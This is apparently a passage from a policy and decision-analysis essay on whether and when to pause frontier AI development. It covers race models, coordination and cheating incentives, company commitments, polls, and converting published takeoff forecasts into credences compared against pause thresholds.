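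Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how large the gap between private and joint thresholds could be. He adds rivals to the takeoff model that he used for pauses. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it. With N laboratories, the hurdle is

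N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

With three laboratories and a discount rate of 0.25 percent, the first term is 0.75 percent, three times the discount rate, because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Competition for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, so a racing laboratory would accept the delay only for a reduction of about 8.3 percent a month. That is 33 times the 0.25 percent that laboratories maximising their joint profits would require. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 percent, the ratio is 6.9.

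Gan assumes that takeoff is certain. If we add to his formula a credence that takeoff has begun, and assume there is no danger otherwise, we can calculate how high that credence must be for laboratories to accept a first extra month of delay. Laboratories acting together would accept it at about 11 percent if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and at about 18 percent if the risk is 25 percent. A laboratory racing alone would have to be certain that takeoff had begun. This last result follows from Gan's choice of κ, which he set so that laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model explains how such racing could be rational, but it is not independent evidence that real laboratories have thresholds this high.

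In all three models of a race to finish first, more competitors generally mean more danger. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. But all three models assume a large prize for finishing early. If customers switched easily to whichever AI system was best that month, finishing first would be worth less and the pressure to race would be weaker.

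### When coordination lowers the threshold

A common pause lowered the invented firm's threshold from "never" to 21 percent, because the firm kept its customers and the pause prevented more of the loss. The 21 percent is the firm's threshold for supporting a common rule, and its threshold for obeying one may be much higher.

Once its rivals have paused, the firm could win their customers by secretly continuing. If cheating would earn $60 billion and, in a takeoff, raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the expected loss to its shareholders would be at most $10 billion, so the firm would cheat even if it were certain that takeoff had begun. An expected penalty of $60 billion would remove the incentive to cheat, however likely the firm thought takeoff was.

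Gan likewise finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. In his model of three laboratories, if one almost stopped capability research anyway, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. A rule that bound all three would lower it to 6 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by a single firm. UChicago News reports that in their model, rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave everyone better off.

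Coordination also depends on how quickly firms would discover cheating. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model. A longer delay in discovery lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. The longest delay at which pacing can survive is about six-sevenths shorter when the constant hazard is 0.6 rather than 0.9, using their discount rate of 3 and the same values of α, β and g as before. Independent evaluators inside companies could help firms discover cheating sooner.

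When firms can respond to cheating, information about capabilities helps to deter it. Armstrong and colleagues found that such information increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other. Transparency is therefore most useful alongside an agreement, and could make an uncontrolled race worse.

Sharing all findings can also remove the incentive to race. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish every advance slow to the pace they would choose together, because none can get ahead. He acknowledges that foreign rivals would also receive the findings, so sharing is not an easy substitute for an agreement.

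Competition law may make it more expensive for companies to agree to a pause. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Gan suggests treating safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. If joining a voluntary pause gave the hypothetical firm a 10 percent chance of losing $50 billion in court, its threshold would rise from 21 to 32 percent. A law requiring the pause would remove most of this risk.

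### Governments with rivals

A government bears more of the loss than a company does, because it counts its citizens' lives. It may also consider falling behind another country very harmful. Suppose it considers a rival's victory a fifth as bad as extinction, and pausing alone for a year would make that victory 10 percentage points more likely. This adds 2 percent of V to the cost of pausing. If the pause removes 4.7 percentage points of risk, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 44 percent.

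*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival. The example shows how they could reach that position. With a threshold of 44 percent and a q of 10 percent, the government already tolerates a 4.4 percent chance of catastrophe. If a unilateral pause prevented only a fifth of the loss, the government would tolerate about a 10 percent chance.

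An article on the national security site Lawfare argues that the military AI race has no finish line, and that rivals copy advances so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up. If this is right, governments may lose much less by pausing than they fear. In the example, if pausing raises the chance of a rival's victory by 2 percentage points instead of 10, the threshold falls from 44 to 10 percent.

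Domestic politics may matter as much as foreign rivals. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that investment in AI could reach 2.5 percent of US output in 2027. If a pause made share prices fall, voters would see the fall immediately and might blame the government, but they would never see a catastrophe that the pause had prevented.

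### The companies' statements and commitments

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that 1,224 employees had signed by the day after the letter's release. According to a count he cites, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind.

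Anthropic's employees may be more worried, but signing the letter was also safer for them because their chief executive had signed. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not entirely independent of the companies. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it played down the danger. He argued that officials would close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large. Mowshowitz replies that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter asked only for preparation, so people could sign it almost regardless of how likely they thought takeoff was.

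In September, Amodei proposed a plan in three parts. AI companies would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part alone. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without sacrificing commercial advantage. In the first table's terms, he believes coordination would make the private cost very low.

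In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause but proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days without requiring its rivals to do the same.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of no return, the waiting periods would add only 84 days. Lifland expects even less, estimating that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the first by about two months and the second by about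 three and a half to five months.

Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Gan's model offers some support for this view, since one laboratory's restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, though that is only 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve. Restraint on this scale could be very worthwhile for society but disastrous for the company's shareholders. However, the model omits foreign rivals, and in Gan's two-country model a leader that paused alone sometimes achieved almost nothing.

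### What the commitments reveal about costs

The 14-day wait roughly shows how little a profit-maximising firm would sacrifice. If the invented firm's year-long pause prevents an expected loss of $5 billion in a takeoff, a four-week delay might prevent about $385 million. At a credence of 10 percent, the delay would be worth $38 million to shareholders. A firm that accepts it might expect it to cost less than that, or its leaders might care about more than the share price.

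Developers might also expect the benefits of waiting to offset its cost. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors adopted some of those practices after job candidates mentioned them. If restraint helps a company recruit researchers, its private cost could be close to zero. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This would be better evidence that the company is willing to bear costs if outsiders could check the amounts.

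OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) argues that democratic governments, rather than any single laboratory, should decide the pace of progress. This could be a sincere view about legitimacy, but it also lets a company avoid slowing down until a law requires it. Under the proposal, a government institute would test the most capable models before release but could not block them.

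The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, also avoids the most expensive commitment. Gan describes its four layers of safety controls: internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Because the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, it leaves the incentive to race unchanged in his model. Even if audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the modeled risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories would also race faster.

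So far, companies have mostly acted alone where they had little to lose and asked for common rules where they had a lot to lose. The race models predict this behavior from firms that take the danger seriously but fear their rivals. Firms that only wanted good publicity might behave the same way. A company could show that it wanted more than publicity by supporting a binding rule that would set it back more than its competitors. For example, the current leader could support a rule that required the leader to wait longest.

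Financial markets make such sacrifices harder. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for restraint, and that AI stocks fell soon afterwards. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. The delay might be a real sacrifice, but it would cost little if the company expected a better price later.

### What polls can show

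Many Americans want slower progress. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites two polls that an AI agent found. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity.

Neither answer reveals a cost–loss ratio. Someone with a 50 percent credence in takeoff and a threshold of 40 percent would want a pause, and so would someone with a credence of 2 percent and a threshold of 1 percent. Both could tell a pollster that AI is advancing too quickly, although one threshold is 40 times the other. The YouGov question is closer to a measure of the perceived overall chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't separate the chance of takeoff from the danger if takeoff happens.

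People may also want slower progress for reasons unrelated to takeoff. A translator who expects AI to take her job could gain from a pause, just as a leading company could gain from a rule that halts its rivals' progress. She might support a pause even if she thought takeoff had no chance of happening. Others may worry about electricity bills or their children's schoolwork. People asked whether AI is moving too quickly also don't have to weigh the downsides of slowing it down. Someone who says yes might change their mind if a pause would delay a treatment they need or shrink their pension.

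A better survey would describe a particular pause, including its length, who must take part and what it would cost each household. It would give each group of respondents a different chance of takeoff, such as 1, 5, 20 or 50 percent, and tell every group how much the pause would reduce the danger if takeoff had begun. If 30 percent of one group supported the pause at a 1 percent chance and 55 percent of another supported it at a 5 percent chance, about a quarter of the public would have thresholds between 1 and 5 percent for that pause.

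## Published credences set against the thresholds

To use a threshold of 2 or 16 percent, we need a credence, p, that takeoff has already begun, but hardly anyone has published one. Forecasters usually estimate the chance that AI will reach some milestone by a certain date, that progress will then be very fast, or that it will end in catastrophe.

### Four different probabilities

A person could consistently give a 10 percent chance that takeoff has begun, a 60 percent chance that it will have begun by the end of 2029, a 30 percent chance that it would be very fast, and a 4 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Only the 10 percent is p, so with a threshold of 16 percent, this person shouldn't pause yet. They would pause by mistake if they used the 60 percent.

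The speed of takeoff affects q and the danger of waiting for evidence, but not p.

Forecasts of catastrophe can mislead in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 1 percent chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 0.08 percent if it is slow. Someone who mistook that 1 percent for p would decide against pausing at a threshold of 1.6 percent. But the forecast is about what rapid progress would cause, not whether takeoff has begun.

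Forecasters can roughly agree about acceleration and still disagree greatly about harm. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. Participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. For four extreme events, such as a COVID-level disaster or world energy use doubling in a year, the experts' medians were all above 18 percent and the superforecasters' all below 0.5 percent. This gap did not close when participants assumed that the acceleration had happened.

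The second disagreement would matter more for a decision about pausing. At the middle cost estimate, the threshold is 1.6 percent if a pause removes 4.7 percentage points of risk, and both 8 and 20 percent are far above it. If a pause removes only 0.3 points, the threshold is 25 percent and both are below it.

The value of p depends on what counts as the start of recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that it doesn't start at one fixed moment. A strict definition lowers p but raises q, because takeoffs that meet it are more dangerous. Suppose a loose definition gives a p of 60 percent and a q of 10 percent, while a strict one gives 20 and 30 percent. With the high cost estimate and an e of 0.47, the thresholds for p are 16 percent under the loose definition and 5.3 percent under the strict one. In both cases p is about 3.8 times the threshold,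 so the definition doesn't affect the decision as long as p and q use the same one.

### From a forecast by date to a credence about now

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published forecasts of when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gave it a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

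To turn this into a credence that takeoff had begun by August, we need to know the time between the start of takeoff and the arrival of the automated coder. If takeoff starts a year before the coder arrives, it had begun by August only if the coder would arrive within the next 12 months. We also need to know how the 60 percent is spread over the 41 months to January 2030. The table compares a constant monthly chance with one that starts at zero and rises steadily.

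| Takeoff starts before the automated coder by | p if the monthly chance is constant | p if the monthly chance rises from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13% | 2% |
| 1 year | 24% | 8% |
| 2 years | 42% | 27% |

The same forecast is therefore compatible with a p of 2 percent or 42 percent. Halstead's figure for 2035 doesn't determine p either. It implies that the monthly chance after 2030 is about half the average before then, but it doesn't show how the chance is spread before 2030.

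The conversion also assumes that an automated coder can't arrive without takeoff. If ordinary progress accounted for 30 percent of the cases in which one arrived within a year, the 24 percent would fall to 16. But a slow takeoff might already have begun and still take many years to produce an automated coder, and allowing for that would raise p.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This makes them less useful for predicting when the automated coder will arrive but more useful for estimating p, because a pause next year would delay the automated coder without changing whether takeoff has begun today.

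### The newest forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts on November 10, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They infer that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

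Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In a debate that Patel hosted later in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a chance above 50 percent for an intelligence explosion that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, put the chance at about 20 percent.

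Larger panels expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel in April and May whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition required a commercial system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80 and 25 percent chances gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039.

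The next table converts these forecasts into rough values of p. It assumes that takeoff starts a year before the milestone and that the monthly chance is constant over the forecast period.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Published chance | Rough p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35–65% | 31–60% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat below 50% | About 40% |
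| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year | 33% | 33% |
| Kokotajlo | AIs more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | Above 50% | Above 28% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Artificial general intelligence by 2039 | About 20% | 2% |

Kokotajlo's value is too low because he expects superintelligence in 2027, so his probability is concentrated early in the period. The panel's 2 percent could be too high, because artificial general intelligence might arrive in the 2030s without a takeoff. It could also be too low, since p would be about 5 percent if takeoff started three years before the milestone instead of one. The panel also answered months before METR's assessment.

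METR's pilot question is closer than most to being about the present. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must start by the beginning of 2027, though most of the progress could come in its second year. But the survey is from August 2025, and requiring the pace to triple is a much stricter test than requiring takeoff to have started.

Older surveys are mainly useful as history. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

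Prediction platforms have trouble asking about p directly, because a question needs an outcome that somebody can later verify. They can ask whether a benchmark score will pass some level by June, but people may still disagree years later about when takeoff began.

### Claims without numbers

Some of the clearest statements about p don't include a number. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* in May that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". This could mean only that companies are automating more of their research, which needn't speed up each new generation. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He called this recursive self-improvement, wrote that "it is starting to happen", and linked to OpenAI's *An Alien Mind* as evidence that other companies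 were seeing it too. His description is very close to the definition of takeoff used here, so his p is presumably high.

Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that a GovAI paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others describes a scenario in which a year's worth of advances happens within weeks, but that its authors consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. Limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent one. The paper warns that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". This conditional warning is a reason to expect waiting to be dangerous, but it doesn't raise p.

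Researchers who expect very capable AI soon can still doubt that it will keep accelerating. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report by 张 from September, covers a discussion among John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. All three thought AI researchers could plausibly become ten times as productive within two years. Schulman expected AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three or four years.

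They also said what would most likely have prevented an explosion if none had happened by 2036. Millidge thought AI might excel on every benchmark but still fail in the real world. Schulman suggested that models might keep seeming brilliant at first and dull after a while because they lack judgement. O'Neill thought further progress might require a new kind of architecture that existing AI could not invent. Any of these problems could stop self-acceleration after a large rise in productivity, so a tenfold gain would not by itself justify a p near 100 percent.

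Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate should center on an explosion at all. If AI can be very dangerous without takeoff, a pause could prevent some harm even in a false alarm. Let b be that harm. The threshold becomes

p* = (C − b)/(eL − b).

If C is 0.075 percent of lives and eL is 4.7 percent, a b of 0.03 percent lowers the threshold from 1.6 to about 1 percent. If b is at least as large as C, the pause is worthwhile at any value of p.

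### Pause now, later or never

The table below compares four of the credences with the thresholds for a one-year pause. The audit is the one from the earlier example, which catches 80 percent of takeoffs and has a 10 percent false-alarm rate. "Now" means that pausing now is better than waiting for the audit, even if takeoff could certainly still be halted after the wait. "Depends" means that the better choice depends on how likely it is that waiting would be too late. "Later" means that the credence is not yet high enough.

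| C, share of lives | Points of risk removed | Threshold | Threshold if waiting is safe | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 33% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075% | 35 | 0.2% | 1% | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.075% | 4.7 | 1.6% | 6.8% | Depends | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.75% | 35 | 2.1% | 9% | Later | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.075% | 0.6 | 12.5% | 39% | Later | Later | Depends | Now |
| 0.75% | 4.7 | 16% | 46% | Later | Later | Depends | Now |
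| 0.75% | 0.6 | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Someone with a credence of 2 percent and a threshold of 16 percent would need more than one alarm from the audit before pausing, because a single alarm would raise their credence to only 14 percent.

People with higher credences also tend to estimate greater danger. The AI Futures Project combines a p of perhaps 31 to 60 percent with an example in which regulation removes 35 percentage points of risk. Those figures imply that it should want a pause now at any of the cost estimates, and it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert combines a p of around 2 percent with a q of about 10 percent. With an e of 0.47, a pause would be barely worthwhile at the middle cost estimate and premature at the high one.

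Patel says that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that society needs a workable plan in either case. The table largely supports them, since credences of 10 and 33 percent lead to the same answer in four of the six rows.

A high credence doesn't determine when to pause. Their debate is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If a later pause would have much more public support and therefore last longer, its e could be higher. In the earlier two-period example, with a credence of only 10 percent, a rise in e to 0.6 justified accepting up to a 39 percent chance of waiting too long. With a credence of 33 percent and the same stakes, the limit is about 17 percent, because a real takeoff is more likely to be under way.

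Christiano argues for a halt narrower than a full pause, in which laboratories stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the most advanced AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if their models were going wrong. This halt would raise the e of any later pause.

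Fist and colleagues come closest to the "later" position. They think the evidence points to rapid progress towards automated AI research but is less clear about how much this will accelerate AI or how dangerous it will be. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they want to prepare first.

### What opponents of a pause must believe

By the same rule, someone who opposes a pause at a credence of p must think that the pause would prevent a loss of less than C/p if takeoff has begun. That limit is five times the cost of the pause at a credence of 20 percent, and about 1.1 times the cost at 90 percent.

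Suppose Amodei's statement that self-improvement is starting corresponds to a p of 90 percent. At the middle estimate of C, doing nothing would be better than a one-year pause only if the pause removed less than 0.083 percentage points of risk. With an e of 0.47, q would have to be below 0.2 percent, and even at the high estimate of C, it would have to be below 1.8 percent.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, which shows that he doesn't believe the danger is that small. The pacing he proposes "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His position therefore implies only that, compared with pacing, a halt would add too little benefit or too much cost.

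That is still a strong claim. In the earlier example with invented shares, pacing prevents 40 percent of the loss and a pause prevents 60 percent. If q is 10 percent, moving from pacing to a pause removes another 2 percentage points of risk. At a credence of 90 percent, this is worth 1.8 percent of V, more than twice the high estimate for the total cost of a one-year pause. Someone who prefers pacing must think that it protects nearly as well as a pause, that q is much lower, or that a pause has some other large cost.

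That cost could be falling behind authoritarian states. At a credence of 90 percent, a pause that removes 4.7 points of risk is worth opposing if it costs more than 4.2 percent of V. If the pause made a rival's victory 10 percentage points more likely, that victory would have to be at least 42 percent as bad as extinction to justify opposing the pause. The earlier example put permanent tyranny at 30 percent as bad, which would not be enough. Amodei could also reply that a pause is infeasible, so its true e is close to zero. The disagreement would then be about whether countries and companies would comply, and better evidence of takeoff wouldn't resolve it.

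Supporting a pause implies a lower limit on the loss someone thinks it would prevent, relative to its cost. Someone who supports one at a credence of 2 percent must think the loss is more than 50 times the cost, while at 60 percent it need only be 1.7 times the cost. Opponents with high credences and supporters with low ones therefore reveal the most about their other estimates. A forecaster with a high credence who supports a pause, or a sceptic who opposes one, reveals very little about how dangerous they think AI is.

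These limits assume that people act on the expected cost to society and not on their own.

### How far to trust the forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. For takeoff, we can check only forecasts of related events, and these have been wrong in both directions.

Panels have often expected too little progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That was five of the 15 problems, only two more than earlier models had solved between them, so the error was smaller than it sounds. In the spring of 2026, experts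 predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before that survey closed.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, their group's scenario of a takeoff in 2027. They found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised the figure to 75 percent.

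The group then erred in the other direction. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If someone had been 80 percent confident in that forecast, and had put the chance of such a speed-up at 40 percent if the forecast was wrong, observing the speed-up would reduce their confidence in the forecast to 29 percent. For part of its November update, the group used the same underlying model after discarding simulations that didn't match METR's findings. The size of the observed speed-up is also uncertain, since METR would not be surprised if the overall factor at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

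The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. It is reasonable to revise a forecast in response to evidence, but revisions this large suggest that the latest forecast could change a lot too.

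Small modeling choices can have similar effects. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of AI's time horizon is than the last. The group has since shifted weight from time horizons to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

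Someone who makes good short-term forecasts isn't necessarily reliable about takeoff. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But someone could expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Erdil, and a year of benchmark results can't show which of them is right.

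The people who publish forecasts also aren't a random sample. METR warns that the eight experts in its pilot were not representative of AI experts. If a fifth of well-informed people have a p above 30 percent, and they are five times as likely as the others to publish a forecast, they would make up 56 percent of published forecasters. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI's effect on society twice, nine months apart, 74 percent changed their answer by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. Anyone who followed only the AI Futures Project would have seen much larger changes.

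Averaging the published figures wouldn't remove these problems, partly because the questions differ. In one question about progress by 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios. A panelist who answered 30 percent for rapid progress might have been certain that exactly 30 percent of the panel would choose it, which is very different from giving rapid progress a 30 percent chance.

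### When an error in p matters

A mistaken credence does harm only if it and the correct credence are on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra expected expense is then eL times the distance between the correct credence and the threshold. eL is 50 times C when the threshold is 2 percent, but only twice C when it is 50 percent.

| Credence used | Correct credence | Extra expense, 2% threshold | Extra expense, 50% threshold |
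|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.5 × C | None |
| 1% | 10% | 4 × C | None |
| 60% | 40% | None | 0.2 × C |
| 40% | 60% | None | 0.2 × C |
| 1% | 90% | 44 × C | 0.8 × C |

With a 2 percent threshold, overestimating the probability can waste at most C, the cost of one unnecessary pause, while underestimating it can lose up to 49 times C. The main danger is treating a small probability as zero. Precision matters little for anyone whose credence is well above the threshold. Erdil's rough p of 10 percent could be almost five times too high, and the AI Futures Project's could be more than 15 times too high, without changing what either should do.

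With a 50 percent threshold, an error of a few points can change the decision for anyone near it, and several forecasters in the table are close. But being wrong in either direction never costs more than C. A government in this position would gain more from checking that its threshold really is 50 percent than from arguing over whether p is 45 or 55 percent.

Small credences are also the hardest to check. A forecaster who gives 2 percent chances to 100 independent events should expect about two of them to happen. If the true chance were 4 percent, two or fewer would still happen 23 percent of the time. Even a long record of similar forecasts might therefore not show whether the forecaster's p of 2 percent should be 4 percent. But at a threshold of 2 percent, this error is tolerable, because not pausing when the correct credence is 4 percent adds C to the expected expense, the same as an unnecessary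 pause.
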